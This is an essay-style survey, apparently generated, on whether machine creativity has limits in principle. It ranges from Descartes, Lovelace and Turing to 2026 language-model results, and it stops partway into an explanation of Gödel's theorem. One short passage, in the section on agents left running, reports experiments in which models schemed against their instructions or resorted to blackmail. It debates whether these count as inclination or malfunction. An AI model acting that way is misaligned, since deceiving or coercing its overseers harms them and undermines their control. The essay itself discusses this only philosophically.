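# Is there a limit in principle to machine creativity?

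## What counts as creative, as a limit and as a machine

Machine creativity means a computer or other artefact making things that people would call creative if a person had made them, such as a proof, a melody, a joke or a chip design. A limit in principle would be some creative work that no machine, or no machine of a certain kind, could do, however much data, computing power and engineering went into the machine. Philosophers and scientists have argued for such limits since the seventeenth century. Each had particular machines in mind, at first clockwork, later programs that follow fixed rules or digital computers in general, and most recently neural networks trained on human writing.

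The successes of AI in 2026 have not ended the argument. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November a proof of the hypothesis, long the most famous open problem about prime numbers, made with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Less than a week later, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, which is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) treats this as moving the goalposts. His better objection is that mathematicians take years to grant a question such prestige, and the best models had been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year, so they would have failed the test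 whatever they could do.

The test therefore fails, but the colleague may still be right. To find out, we would have to ask him what he meant by creativity, what kind of limit he had in mind and which machines he was talking about.

### Creative products and creative makers

Most definitions start from the product. Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is both new and valuable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) calls "the standard definition". The value condition excludes things like a random string of letters, which may be new but worthless. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose distinctions most of this literature uses, adds that the product must be surprising. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) points out that most patent laws set similar conditions, requiring an invention to be useful, not previously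 disclosed and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Machines met that standard long ago. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) mentions an AI program from the early 1980s that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip good enough for a patent.

Value is the hardest part to judge. Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, and Boden concludes from cases like his that deciding what is creative can never be purely scientific, because it needs a social judgement. The Riemann proof has already provoked a dispute over value. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give mathematicians something they can understand and share, and that millions of lines of machine-checkable code do not. One could accept that the proof lacks this part of its proper value and still think the machine had done something creative.

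Boden separates ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new to history. Newton's calculus was new to him even if Leibniz had got there first, and people don't think less of Newton for that. Boden treats novelty to the maker as basic, since whatever is new to history is also new to its maker. This distinction is easy to apply to people but awkward to apply to a language model (a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and usually trained further by reward). The training text includes almost the whole Web, so when a model produces an old idea, observers can rarely tell whether it reinvented the idea or recalled it. In practice, this pushes people towards demanding novelty to history from machines, a standard that most human creativity would fail.

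Boden also distinguishes three ways new ideas come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The other two kinds involve a conceptual space, the set of possibilities that a field's accepted rules or style allow. Exploratory creativity searches this space. Dickens did this when he described Scrooge by putting six adjectives before "old sinner", a construction that English grammar already allowed. Transformational creativity changes the space itself. August Kekulé had to drop the constraint that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms to propose that benzene is a ring. Chemists then spent many years exploring the aromatic compounds that this change had made thinkable.

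People who believe in a limit often accept that machines can manage combination and exploration, but deny that they can manage transformation. Franceschelli and Musolesi take roughly this position about systems built on language models. Such a system picks each step by predicting what is likely given the human text it was trained on, so, they argue, it can fill gaps in a space but not break out of it. But Boden draws no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or deep. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open and potentially unsolvable problem. The claim that machines will never transform a field can't be tested unless the people making it say beforehand which changes would count. Boden also holds that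 even Mozart, and even Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring, so a limit on transformation alone would leave most of art and science open to machines.

Many who say that machines cannot create allow that a machine might make a poem or a theorem, but deny that it would make it *creatively*. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) discusses at length an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person was merely lucky. Many philosophers infer that creating requires agency, meaning acting for reasons or aims of one's own. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, accepts that language models make new and valuable things but denies them the richer sort of creativity that people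 prize in each other.

The two claims need different evidence. "No machine could make such things" is a factual claim, as Boden says, and one good example refutes it. "No machine could make them creatively" is compatible with any output, including the Riemann proof, so the only way to argue about it is to examine how machines work or what "creative" means. A critic who switches from the first claim to the second each time a machine succeeds has changed the subject. But not everyone who holds the second claim arrived at it that way. Gaut published the paint example in 2010, before modern language models existed.

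### Five ways a limit could arise

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts skeptical arguments about language models into five categories, according to the kind of barrier each argument depends on. The paper is about human-level use of language, but the categories fit any creative task.

The most drastic possibility is that the task is not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure, and so no computer program, gets it right in every case. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that such tasks exist. The standard example is determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Guerzhoy includes in this category the argument that Gödel's theorem limits what AI can work out by reasoning, an argument the physicist Roger Penrose has pressed. Nobody has shown that finding a fruitful conjecture or writing a good novel is uncomputable,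 and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a proof would need a mathematical definition of a good novel.

A task may also be computable but intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows impractically fast as the problem gets larger. If each added element doubles the work, a problem with 100 elements takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Claims that a task is intractable usually rest on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved assumption that solutions to some problems are quick to check but not quick to find. These claims also tend to be about worst cases. A composer doesn't need the best possible fugue, and finding a good one may be easy even if finding the best is infeasible.

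Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments make only the weaker claim that the task is unlearnable, meaning that a network that could do it may well exist, but training would not produce it from any feasible amount of data. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller saw the language model GPT-2 fail to complete "Three plus five equals" and judged the problem beyond any model that learns from text alone. GPT-3, published the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy reads their prediction as a claim about learnability, and on that reading more training was enough to refute it.

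A network's design may also be too simple to represent a solution, however long anyone trains it. There are proofs of this for some designs. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, and no such model can add every pair of whole numbers, because in long enough numbers the digits that matter fall outside its window. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved comparable results in 1969 for the perceptron, a neural network with a single layer. These proofs are permanent, but they apply only to those designs.

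Guerzhoy's remaining category is the view that the activity is not computation, so looking for an algorithm for it is a category error. Bender and Koller's further claim, that a model cannot in principle learn meaning from the form of words alone, falls into this category. Guerzhoy notes that such arguments are hard to state formally. They also need not imply that a machine will fail at anything, which makes them similar to the claim that machines do not make things creatively.

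Guerzhoy distinguishes asserting that a task is uncomputable or intractable from suggesting that it *may* be. The assertion needs a proof, whereas the suggestion is a conjecture or an intuition and should be treated as one.

A limit *in principle* is a barrier that no amount of data, computing power or engineering would remove for the stated kind of machine, while a practical limit is one that better methods or more resources could remove. Uncomputability is a limit in principle for every digital computer, and a lack of representational capacity is one for the design in question. Intractability is a less clear case because unlimited time would remove it, but this makes no practical difference when a problem takes more steps than any physical computer could perform. Unlearnability is a limit in principle only for a given training method, which researchers can change.

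In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) similarly separate objections that make digital consciousness improbable from objections that would make it impossible. They remark that criticism of today's algorithms can be taken as a guide to finding one that works. Something like this has already happened with creativity. In 2009 Boden thought that combinational creativity was the hardest of the three kinds for AI, because no system had the knowledge that lets an ordinary adult see why Shakespeare's image of sleep as a knitter is apt. She called the obstacle extremely difficult to overcome but "not impossible in principle". Models trained on the Web have since acquired much of that knowledge, and Franceschelli and Musolesi now treat combination as something such systems do.

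### Which machine

"Machine" covers a great deal. Running roughly from the narrow to the general, the kinds that matter here are:

- a fixed program, which follows rules that its programmers wrote and never alters them;
- a language model by itself, producing text in response to a prompt;
- an agent system with a checker, in which a program runs a language model in a loop with tools, memory and feedback, and a separate procedure tests what it proposes (Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, is such a checker);
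- a system that learns by acting in the world, so that its own trials supply data that no human text contains;
- a brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would;
- any digital computer, whatever software it runs;
- any artefact, including devices that exploit physical processes no digital computer could imitate.

A limit on all digital computers would apply to every program in the list, but a limit on language models might not apply even to the agent systems built around them. Suppose a model has a one in ten thousand chance of hitting on the right idea in each independent attempt. The model is useless by itself, but a system that combines it with a checker able to recognise the right idea has a more than 99 per cent chance of success in fifty thousand attempts. This method requires a reliable checker, which is available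 in mathematics but not in poetry, and it fails if the model's chance of producing the idea is exactly zero.

Nobody can build a brain emulation, but it is on the list because it is a good test of sweeping claims. Anyone who says that no digital computer could write a great novel has to say that an emulation of a great novelist's brain couldn't either, and explain what would go wrong.

It also matters whether "machine" means only digital computers or artefacts in general. Some theorists have argued that a program can never acquire a fundamentally new capacity, such as a first sense organ, because its programmer settles in advance what kinds of data can reach it. Boden allows that this may be true of pure simulations, but gives a counterexample in physical hardware. Researchers at the University of Sussex were using an evolutionary program, which makes random changes and keeps the fittest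 results, to breed oscillator circuits, and it unexpectedly produced a primitive radio receiver. The circuit picked up a signal from a nearby PC monitor, and its behaviour depended on incidental details such as a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. The researchers had given the program no information about radio waves. Boden admits that no one could count on repeating the result, but it was possible because the machine was in physical contact with its surroundings.

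### The argument from the physical brain

The main argument that no limit exists starts from something that everybody agrees can create, a human being.

1. A person's creative capacities depend entirely on how that person's brain works.
2. A digital computer could calculate the physics of the brain closely enough to reproduce how it works.
3. A system that works in the same way as a creative brain has the same creative capacities.
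4. So some digital computer could have the creative capacities of any given person.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar argument about intelligence in general. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will amount to human-level AI. He supports the first step by noting that every other organ appears to be a system of law-governed parts, and the brain seems to be no exception. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind does part of the thinking will reject this step, and will need to explain where in the brain the laws of physics stop holding.

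Chalmers's second step relies on the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes. Penrose denies this because he thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism, and that if nature can build a mechanism that exploits such processes, perhaps engineers can too. This is a good reply, but if Penrose is right, the argument supports only creative artefacts that exploit those processes, and no longer supports creative digital computers.

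The word "closely" raises a further worry, because Chalmers defines emulation as simulation detailed enough to replicate *approximate* patterns of behaviour. That may be enough for intelligence, but it is less obviously enough for creativity. An emulation might reproduce a chemist's conversation, habits and routine work fairly well and still lack the rare insight that produced the benzene ring. The second premise therefore requires more than a rough likeness. The emulation must produce ideas of the same quality about as often as the chemist, though not the same ideas at the same times. If a computer can simulate the microphysics to any degree of accuracy, it can meet this requirement, though nobody can now estimate how much computation that would take.

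The third premise has two parts that are easily confused. The first is that an emulation would produce the same sorts of work as a brain, which is hard to doubt if it does what the brain does. The second is that it would also understand the work or mean something by it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block hold that a system could match human behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees but sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Creativity could be measured the same way, which would establish that a machine could make such works but leave open whether it would make them creatively.

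Even if every premise is true, the argument establishes only that one sort of creative machine is possible. An emulation that needed a century for each thought would satisfy it. Guerzhoy offers an argument that bears on whether such a machine could be practical. It supposes that producing creatures with human language is an intractable problem unless P = NP. The Earth, a physical system, did produce them, so either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such luck. A more modest response is to doubt the supposition and conclude that the problem was never intractable. Either way, the argument carries limited weight, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows as problems get larger, and evolution solved one case, using a whole planet over billions of years.

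Most arguments for a limit, old and new, either deny one of the three premises or concern only particular machines. Dualists reject the first premise. Those who appeal to Gödel's theorem usually dispute the second, and those who think that only living things can create mainly dispute the third. Mathematical results about models trained on human text do not challenge any of the premises, and neither does Brainard's case against creative AI. She grants that nothing obviously rules out an artificial system with the capacities of a brain, and restricts her claim to the language models publicly available in the summer of 2023.

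## Descartes, Lovelace and Turing, 1637 to 1950

René Descartes is the best known of the dualists who deny that the brain alone can account for the mind, and he reached this view partly by thinking about machines. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) explains that scientists of Descartes's day saw the world as a machine whose parts act on one another only by contact, like the gears and levers in the devices that skilled artisans were then building. Descartes thought animals were machines of this kind, and he expected to explain nearly everything in nature the same way, with ordinary human speech as the main exception.

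In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was whether it could use speech appropriately. He allowed that a machine might utter words, and even respond to what people did to it, such as by crying out in pain when someone touched a particular spot. But it would never vary its words to answer sensibly whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. The second test was whether it could reason across all kinds of situations. A machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, and people could tell from its failures that it acted from the arrangement of its parts, without understanding. Descartes argued that reason serves in every situation, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action.

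This is a good argument against clockwork. A language of only a thousand words has 10³⁰ strings of ten words, and if one in a trillion makes sense, a person could still say a billion billion things. No clockmaker could build in a separate response to each. Descartes claimed only that it was "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, for a machine to have enough different parts to cope with all of life. His second test therefore rests on a shortage of parts, which is a practical limit. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, similarly treated the complaint that machines lack diversity of behaviour as just another way of saying that they lack storage capacity. He noted that a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare until fairly recently.

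Descartes's speech test predicted that no machine could answer aptly whatever people say to it, but language models now do so for almost anything. A language model by itself does not pass his test of all-round reason, which covers nursing and carpentry as well as conversation. However, the reasoning behind that test no longer holds, because Descartes assumed that each kind of action needs its own mechanism, and a single mechanism that learns can acquire many kinds.

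### Endless sentences and apt ones

Some of Descartes's modern admirers think he noticed something deeper than variety. In *The Galilean Challenge* (2017), Chomsky splits the problem of speech in two. One part is how a finite body can produce endless new sentences. Nobody in the seventeenth century could explain this, but in the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians worked out how a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many results. Chomsky's own proposal uses an operation called Merge, which takes two existing items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. Merge combines "read" and "books" into {read, books}, then combines "will" with that result to form {will, {read, books}}. It can go on forever because each output can serve as an input.

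The other part is how people use this ability. What they say is usually, in Chomsky's words, "appropriate to circumstances but not caused by them". He calls this the creative aspect of language use and says it remains a mystery. He borrows an image from two neuroscientists who study a much simpler voluntary act, raising an arm. They say scientists have some idea of the design of the puppet and its strings but lack insight into the mind of the puppeteer.

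"Creative" here has little to do with whether a work is new and valuable. By Chomsky's standard, someone who remarks that the neighbours have painted their door has used language creatively. A machine could produce a celebrated theorem without being creative in this sense. The philosophical paper *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) makes this point about language models and the agent systems built on them. It calls the power to produce new structures *productivity* and reserves *creativity* for using that power freely and aptly. It accepts that an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, but holds that the disproof shows great productivity and no creativity.

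A language model produces an output only when it receives an input, and an observer can identify that input without knowing what the output will be. Chomsky argued in 1959 that this is usually impossible with people. He was criticising the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain speech as responses controlled by stimuli. If someone in front of a painting said "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled the response. But the same person might have said that the painting hung crooked or clashed with the wallpaper, and Skinner would then have named a different property. He could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so his theory could not predict what the person would say.

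The paper also argues that a model's replies fit the situation because developers keep training it until its outputs suit human purposes. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam and that its successor, GPT-4, scored in the top tenth. On this account, GPT-4 merely functions better than GPT-3.5, as a better thermostat would, and people set the standard it meets. The paper's title comes from Chomsky's version of Descartes's point, that circumstances may incite and incline a person to speak, but only a machine is impelled.

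### Does human speech lack causes?

A prompt explains why a language model replies at all, just as a question usually explains why a person does, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one reply rather than another. Explaining that would require the billions of numbers set in training, and often the outcome of a random choice as well. If someone asks a model to comment on a painting, nobody can tell from the request alone whether it will mention Dutch art or the wallpaper. Chomsky's objection to Skinner concerned the content of what people say, and the content of a model's reply is just as hard to predict from its immediate surroundings.

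Failing to find a cause also does not show that there is none. Turing had an example that fits this case well, though he used it against a different argument, that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used only a thousand units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a single new one. Every reply had a cause that was simple by the standards of a brain, yet an observer could have watched for years without finding the rule. Turing concluded that no amount of observation entitles people to say that they have searched enough and that there are no laws to find.

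A defender of Chomsky could answer that Turing's observer knew which number had gone in, whereas with speech even the stimulus is unknown. But if the program had a memory, and each reply depended on every number it had received since it started, an observer who saw only the latest number could not say what the program was responding to. A human speaker's replies can likewise depend on decades of history, as well as on hunger, moods and unfinished thoughts.

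*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* anticipates this appeal to complexity. It argues that even a complete map of what happens in the body during speech would not explain how a remark comes to fit its situation, because any explanation of the fit has to mention meanings and reasons, which takes for granted the ability in question. This may be right about explanation, but it does not show that the causes are missing. When a chess program moves its rook to protect its queen, one can explain the move by its purpose or by the electronics, and both explanations can be true.

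Both the paper and Chomsky allow that science could explain speech. The paper says the explanation may not match present ideas of causality. Chomsky suggests that free action may be neither determined nor random, and that human minds may be unable to grasp how, much as rats cannot learn a maze whose turns follow the prime numbers. He adds that this would be a fact about human understanding and would not rule out an intelligible theory. Even Descartes, in the passage Chomsky quotes, says only that people do not *feel* that any external force determines their choices. So the evidence supports the modest claim that nobody can at present identify the causes of most of what people say. If Chomsky's suggestion is right, nobody could design the ability to speak freely from a blueprint, but someone might still copy it from a brain or train it into a machine without understanding it.

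Brain emulation illustrates the difficulty. An emulated speaker would be a program whose speech depended on its inputs and stored state. If the original person's speech was free of stimulus, in the sense that it had no identifiable trigger, the emulation's speech would be too. Anyone who denies this must return to Descartes's dualism and say that something other than the physics of the brain was at work in the person.

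### An agent left running

One real difference remains, which is that people start conversations and sometimes decline to join them, whereas a language model by itself computes only when something runs it. The obvious way to remove this difference is to run the model in a loop so that it keeps working without new prompts.

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* rejects this. Its example of agents left to act on their own is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days the agents had written more than 120,000 posts, some about forming unions and some about a new religion called Crustafarianism. But people had to register their agents and tell them what to post about, and the agents' software had a "heartbeat" function that periodically prompted them to take part. The paper concludes that the agents' behaviour was still a function of identifiable inputs,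 even where some time passed between input and action.

Moltbook is an easy case for the paper. A harder case would be an agent that receives one instruction on a Monday, to look after a laboratory's records. By Thursday it has taken thousands of steps, and nearly everything it now reads is its own notes or the results of its own actions. Without being asked, it writes to a researcher to point out that two experiments from different years contradict each other. The message can be traced back to Monday's instruction and the files, but so could the same message from a human assistant who started work on Monday, and the assistant's message would count as a free and apt use of language. People also have bodily clocks, and a timer that wakes the agent every half hour determines when it acts but not what it says.

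The paper is right that adding randomness would not help, since random remarks are rarely apt. Its stronger point is that the agent serves other people's ends. It asks for behaviour that others find appropriate without thinking of the machine as an extension of themselves. But this requires the machine to have aims of its own, which has little to do with stimuli. It is also unclear what would meet this requirement. In experiments, models have schemed against their instructions or resorted to blackmail, which one might take as signs of inclination. The paper classes these as malfunctions because the output was still a function of the test environment. If a model that obeys is functioning and a model that disobeys is malfunctioning, nothing it does could count as being inclined. Descartes and his follower Géraud de Cordemoy meant their tests for a stranger whose insides nobody could see, whereas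 the 2026 version works only if the tester already knows that the stranger is a machine.

A long-running agent could therefore qualify on any test of behaviour alone. The limit the paper describes holds for a model that waits for a prompt, and a programmer can remove it by running the model in a loop. Descartes's test did not require unprompted speech, only apt replies to what people say in the machine's presence.

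### Lovelace's sentence

Two centuries after Descartes, machines had become more general. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed, but never built, an Analytical Engine that would carry out any sequence of arithmetical operations. The operator would set the sequence with punched cards like those that controlled the patterns on Jacquard's silk looms. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of Babbage's lectures on the engine in 1842. Ada Lovelace translated it into English the following year and added long notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage.

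Lovelace opens the last of her *Notes by the Translator* (1843) by warning that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing, then undervalue it once they find that they were wrong. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she writes. "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She says the engine can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new truths, and serves to make available what people already know. But she adds that people would have to rearrange mathematics to prepare it for the engine, and that this would probably throw "new lights" on the subject and so affect the science itself.

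Later writers have drawn at least three claims from the passage:

- **Orders.** A machine does only what people have ordered it to do.
- **Novelty.** A machine never produces anything new, or never surprises anyone.
- **Credit.** Whatever a machine produces, the credit belongs to the people behind it.

Lovelace did not make the novelty claim. She stresses that the engine can find answers nobody has worked out, provided that somebody knows which operations to perform. Her main example is the Bernoulli numbers, each of which can be calculated from the ones before, and she describes how the engine could continue the sequence indefinitely. She also imagines inventing arbitrary laws and setting the engine to work on them, which would give results that people "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expects little practical use from this. The engine might even compose elaborate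 music of any length if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form. The passage comes closest to the orders claim, but it lacks the word "only", as Turing pointed out in a footnote. It says that the engine can do anything we know how to order, and that it will not find truths on its own account.

### Turing's replies

Turing made the sentence famous by listing it among the objections to the idea that machines could think. He gave several replies of uneven quality.

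Turing began by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had said that Lovelace's words do not rule out a machine that thinks for itself, although the machines of the time did not seem to have this property. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate something, the engine could too. Lovelace's remark about one unbuilt machine therefore becomes a claim about all digital computers, which is much harder to defend.

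Turing next took up the objection that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked whether anyone can be sure that their own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. This shows that a standard strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude people, but it doesn't show that machines can be original.

Turing thought a better version of Lovelace's objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him very often, largely because he calculated what they would do hurriedly and carelessly. A critic might reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and did the machine no credit. Turing responded that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book.

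This argument is weak so far, because surprise can come from the observer's own mistake, as when a man misreads a railway timetable and is surprised when the train leaves. Turing's best reply explains why people believe that machines cannot surprise them. They wrongly assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would have no value, and a machine that did nothing else would add nothing to what its programmer knew. But the standard axioms of set theory had been in print for decades before Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from them.

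In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. As Bozenhard recounts in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, an Oxford thesis, it proved most of the theorems in one chapter, and for one of them it found a more elegant proof than the book's. Its makers had not known that this proof existed, so the novelty claim was false even for programs that followed fixed rules.

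Turing's remaining replies concern machines that learn. He compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it grows until the pile destroys itself. He thought that most human minds are sub-critical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, but that a few turn one idea into a whole theory. If each idea leads on average to half an idea, one idea from outside produces an average total of two, including itself, before the process stops. If each leads to nine-tenths of an idea, the total is ten. Above one, the process can go on without end. Turing asked whether a machine could be made super-critical, and admitted that the comparison was not an argument. For an agent left running, though, the comparison suggests asking how much comes of the initial prompt and whether the agent's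 later ideas are any good, which are better questions than whether somebody prompted it.

Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The experimenter would build a simple child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a remedy. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, making the machine more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. These signals convey little information, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. Turing had tried this with one child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

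Turing saw that a learning machine could seem paradoxical, because learning would have to change rules that are supposed to describe completely how the machine will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws can change. In a modern neural network, the fixed rules are the network's arithmetic and the procedure for adjusting its numbers, and learning changes those numbers. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore thought it strange to say that such a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

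### Surprising people and originating something

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered Lovelace's claim about originating by discussing surprise, which she never mentioned. Either can occur without the other. A rainbow may surprise someone though it originates nothing, and a friend known for her brilliance may produce an original theorem without surprising anyone.

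Delacroix distinguishes trivial surprises, which only reveal that we calculated badly or lacked information, from those that make us revise our understanding of something. She also distinguishes "co-produced" surprises, which come partly from another's effort to be original, from those that depend entirely on how the surprised person interprets events. Turing's slips in calculation gave him trivial surprises that nobody had tried to produce. On her view, only a co-produced surprise that changes our understanding has much to do with Lovelace's point.

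Her test case is "move 37", played in 2016 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. No expert had expected the move, and it led experts to rethink their strategy. Delacroix accepts that this was no trivial surprise, but says that the experts, not AlphaGo, originated something, by seeing what the move meant. In her view, to originate something, one has to interpret the expectations that people share and challenge them while still making sense to those people. AlphaGo had *operational* autonomy, like a pupil who has mastered long division, but it could not question the norms it worked under or understand how others would receive its moves.

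Delacroix is right about surprise, and her criticism defeats Turing's reply from his own slipshod arithmetic. His point about hidden consequences still holds. Knowing the rules of Go is not enough to know which moves are good, yet Delacroix says that AlphaGo merely made available what experts were already acquainted with, since they knew the rules. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms has only made available what colleagues already knew, and few people would say that of Wiles's proof. Turing warned against exactly this assumption, that anyone who knows the premises also knows what follows from them. It is also odd to give the experts all the credit for move 37, since they recognised a good move that somebody or something else had found.

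AlphaGo made no effort to say something new to an audience, which is what Delacroix requires. She holds that such an effort counts even when it fails, so her requirement concerns the maker, not the quality of the product. She does not treat it as a limit in principle. An earlier version of her article, *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (Delacroix, 2017), allows that machines might originate something if their powers of interpretation improved. She suggests reversing Turing's question and asking whether we can surprise a computer in a way that changes its understanding. In 2021 she thought the machines of the day fell far short of this. Since then, language models trained on what audiences have written have learned a great deal about what audiences expect. It is harder to say whether that amounts to interpretation in her sense, and she thinks no test in the form of a game could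 settle it.

### When machines learn what their makers do not know

Learning affects the orders claim most. In one sense the claim is still true of every digital computer. A neural network does its arithmetic exactly as its program specifies, and engineers know how to order it to adjust its numbers so that it predicts text better or earns more reward. But they do not know how to order it to disprove a conjecture of Erdős's, because they do not know the disproof. When the reward only reflects whether a checker accepts the answer, each attempt gives the machine at most one bit of information, and nobody has told it how to get the answer right. The orders claim therefore holds for the training procedure but not for much of what the trained machine can do. In the sense in which it is still true, the claim sets no limit, because it is compatible with any output. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues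 used the other sense in their 2001 Lovelace Test, which asks for an output that the machine's own designers cannot explain.

Lovelace also said that the engine cannot anticipate truths and only helps with what people already know. That is a factual claim, and it no longer holds for machines in general, since mathematicians learned something new from the Erdős disproof.

The credit claim is harder to refute, because each time one version fails, someone can restate it in another form. Bozenhard distinguishes several versions. One credits programmers because they wrote the rules, but the programmers of learning machines often cannot say what rules their machines follow. This version was doubtful even for fixed programs, since none of the people who wrote the chess program Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov, as it did in 1997. Another version credits people because they supply the machine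 with data and electricity. Bozenhard replies that Velázquez could not have painted without a brush, and that nearly all art and science depends on tools. A third credits people because the machine learned from human works, but Picasso also studied Cézanne and El Greco before he broke with their ways of painting.

These replies show that depending on others does not by itself cancel credit, but not that a language model depends on others only as much as Picasso did. It was trained on far more text than any person could read, and a painter who skilfully recombined other people's pictures would deserve less credit than one who found a new way to paint. How much an output depends on the training text has to be judged case by case. If a model proves a result that was unproved when its training ended, the text cannot have contained the proof, though it may have contained most of the ideas. With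 a sonnet, it is usually hard to tell how much came from the text. "Credit" can also mean praise, which people normally give only to someone who meant to do what they did. In that sense, no amount of learning refutes the credit claim, because it has become the claim that machines do not make things creatively. Margaret Boden later separated this question from three others in Lovelace's remark, about what computers can do or help us to understand.

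Turing's point about universality applies here too. With enough storage and time, Babbage's Analytical Engine could run the programs that train and operate a language model. If those programs can find truths that nobody knew, the engine could in principle find them too. Lovelace's sentence was still an accurate guide to what anyone in 1843 could have got the engine to do.

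## The argument from Gödel's theorem, 1961 to 2026

Lovelace described what one engine could do, while the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove a limit on every possible machine that follows rules. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that minds cannot be explained as machines. Roger Penrose later revived the argument and added a conjecture about the physics of the brain. Most logicians think the argument fails, but understanding why requires some logic.

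### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both must be explicit enough for a computer to check whether a text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the usual rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

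In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems. The first, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, is that every consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement of arithmetic neither proved nor disproved. The second is that no such system can prove the arithmetical formula that expresses its own consistency.

Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose each symbol of the system has a number. A formula whose three symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 2 can then have the code 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a code too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "p is the code of a proof of the formula with code q" becomes an ordinary, though very complicated, relation between two numbers. For any given p and q, the system can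 prove either that the relation holds or that it doesn't.

Gödel then constructed a sentence, G, which the system proves to be equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G". People often put this by saying that G says of itself that it cannot be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that this is loose talk, since G is a statement about numbers, but it makes the reasoning easier to follow:

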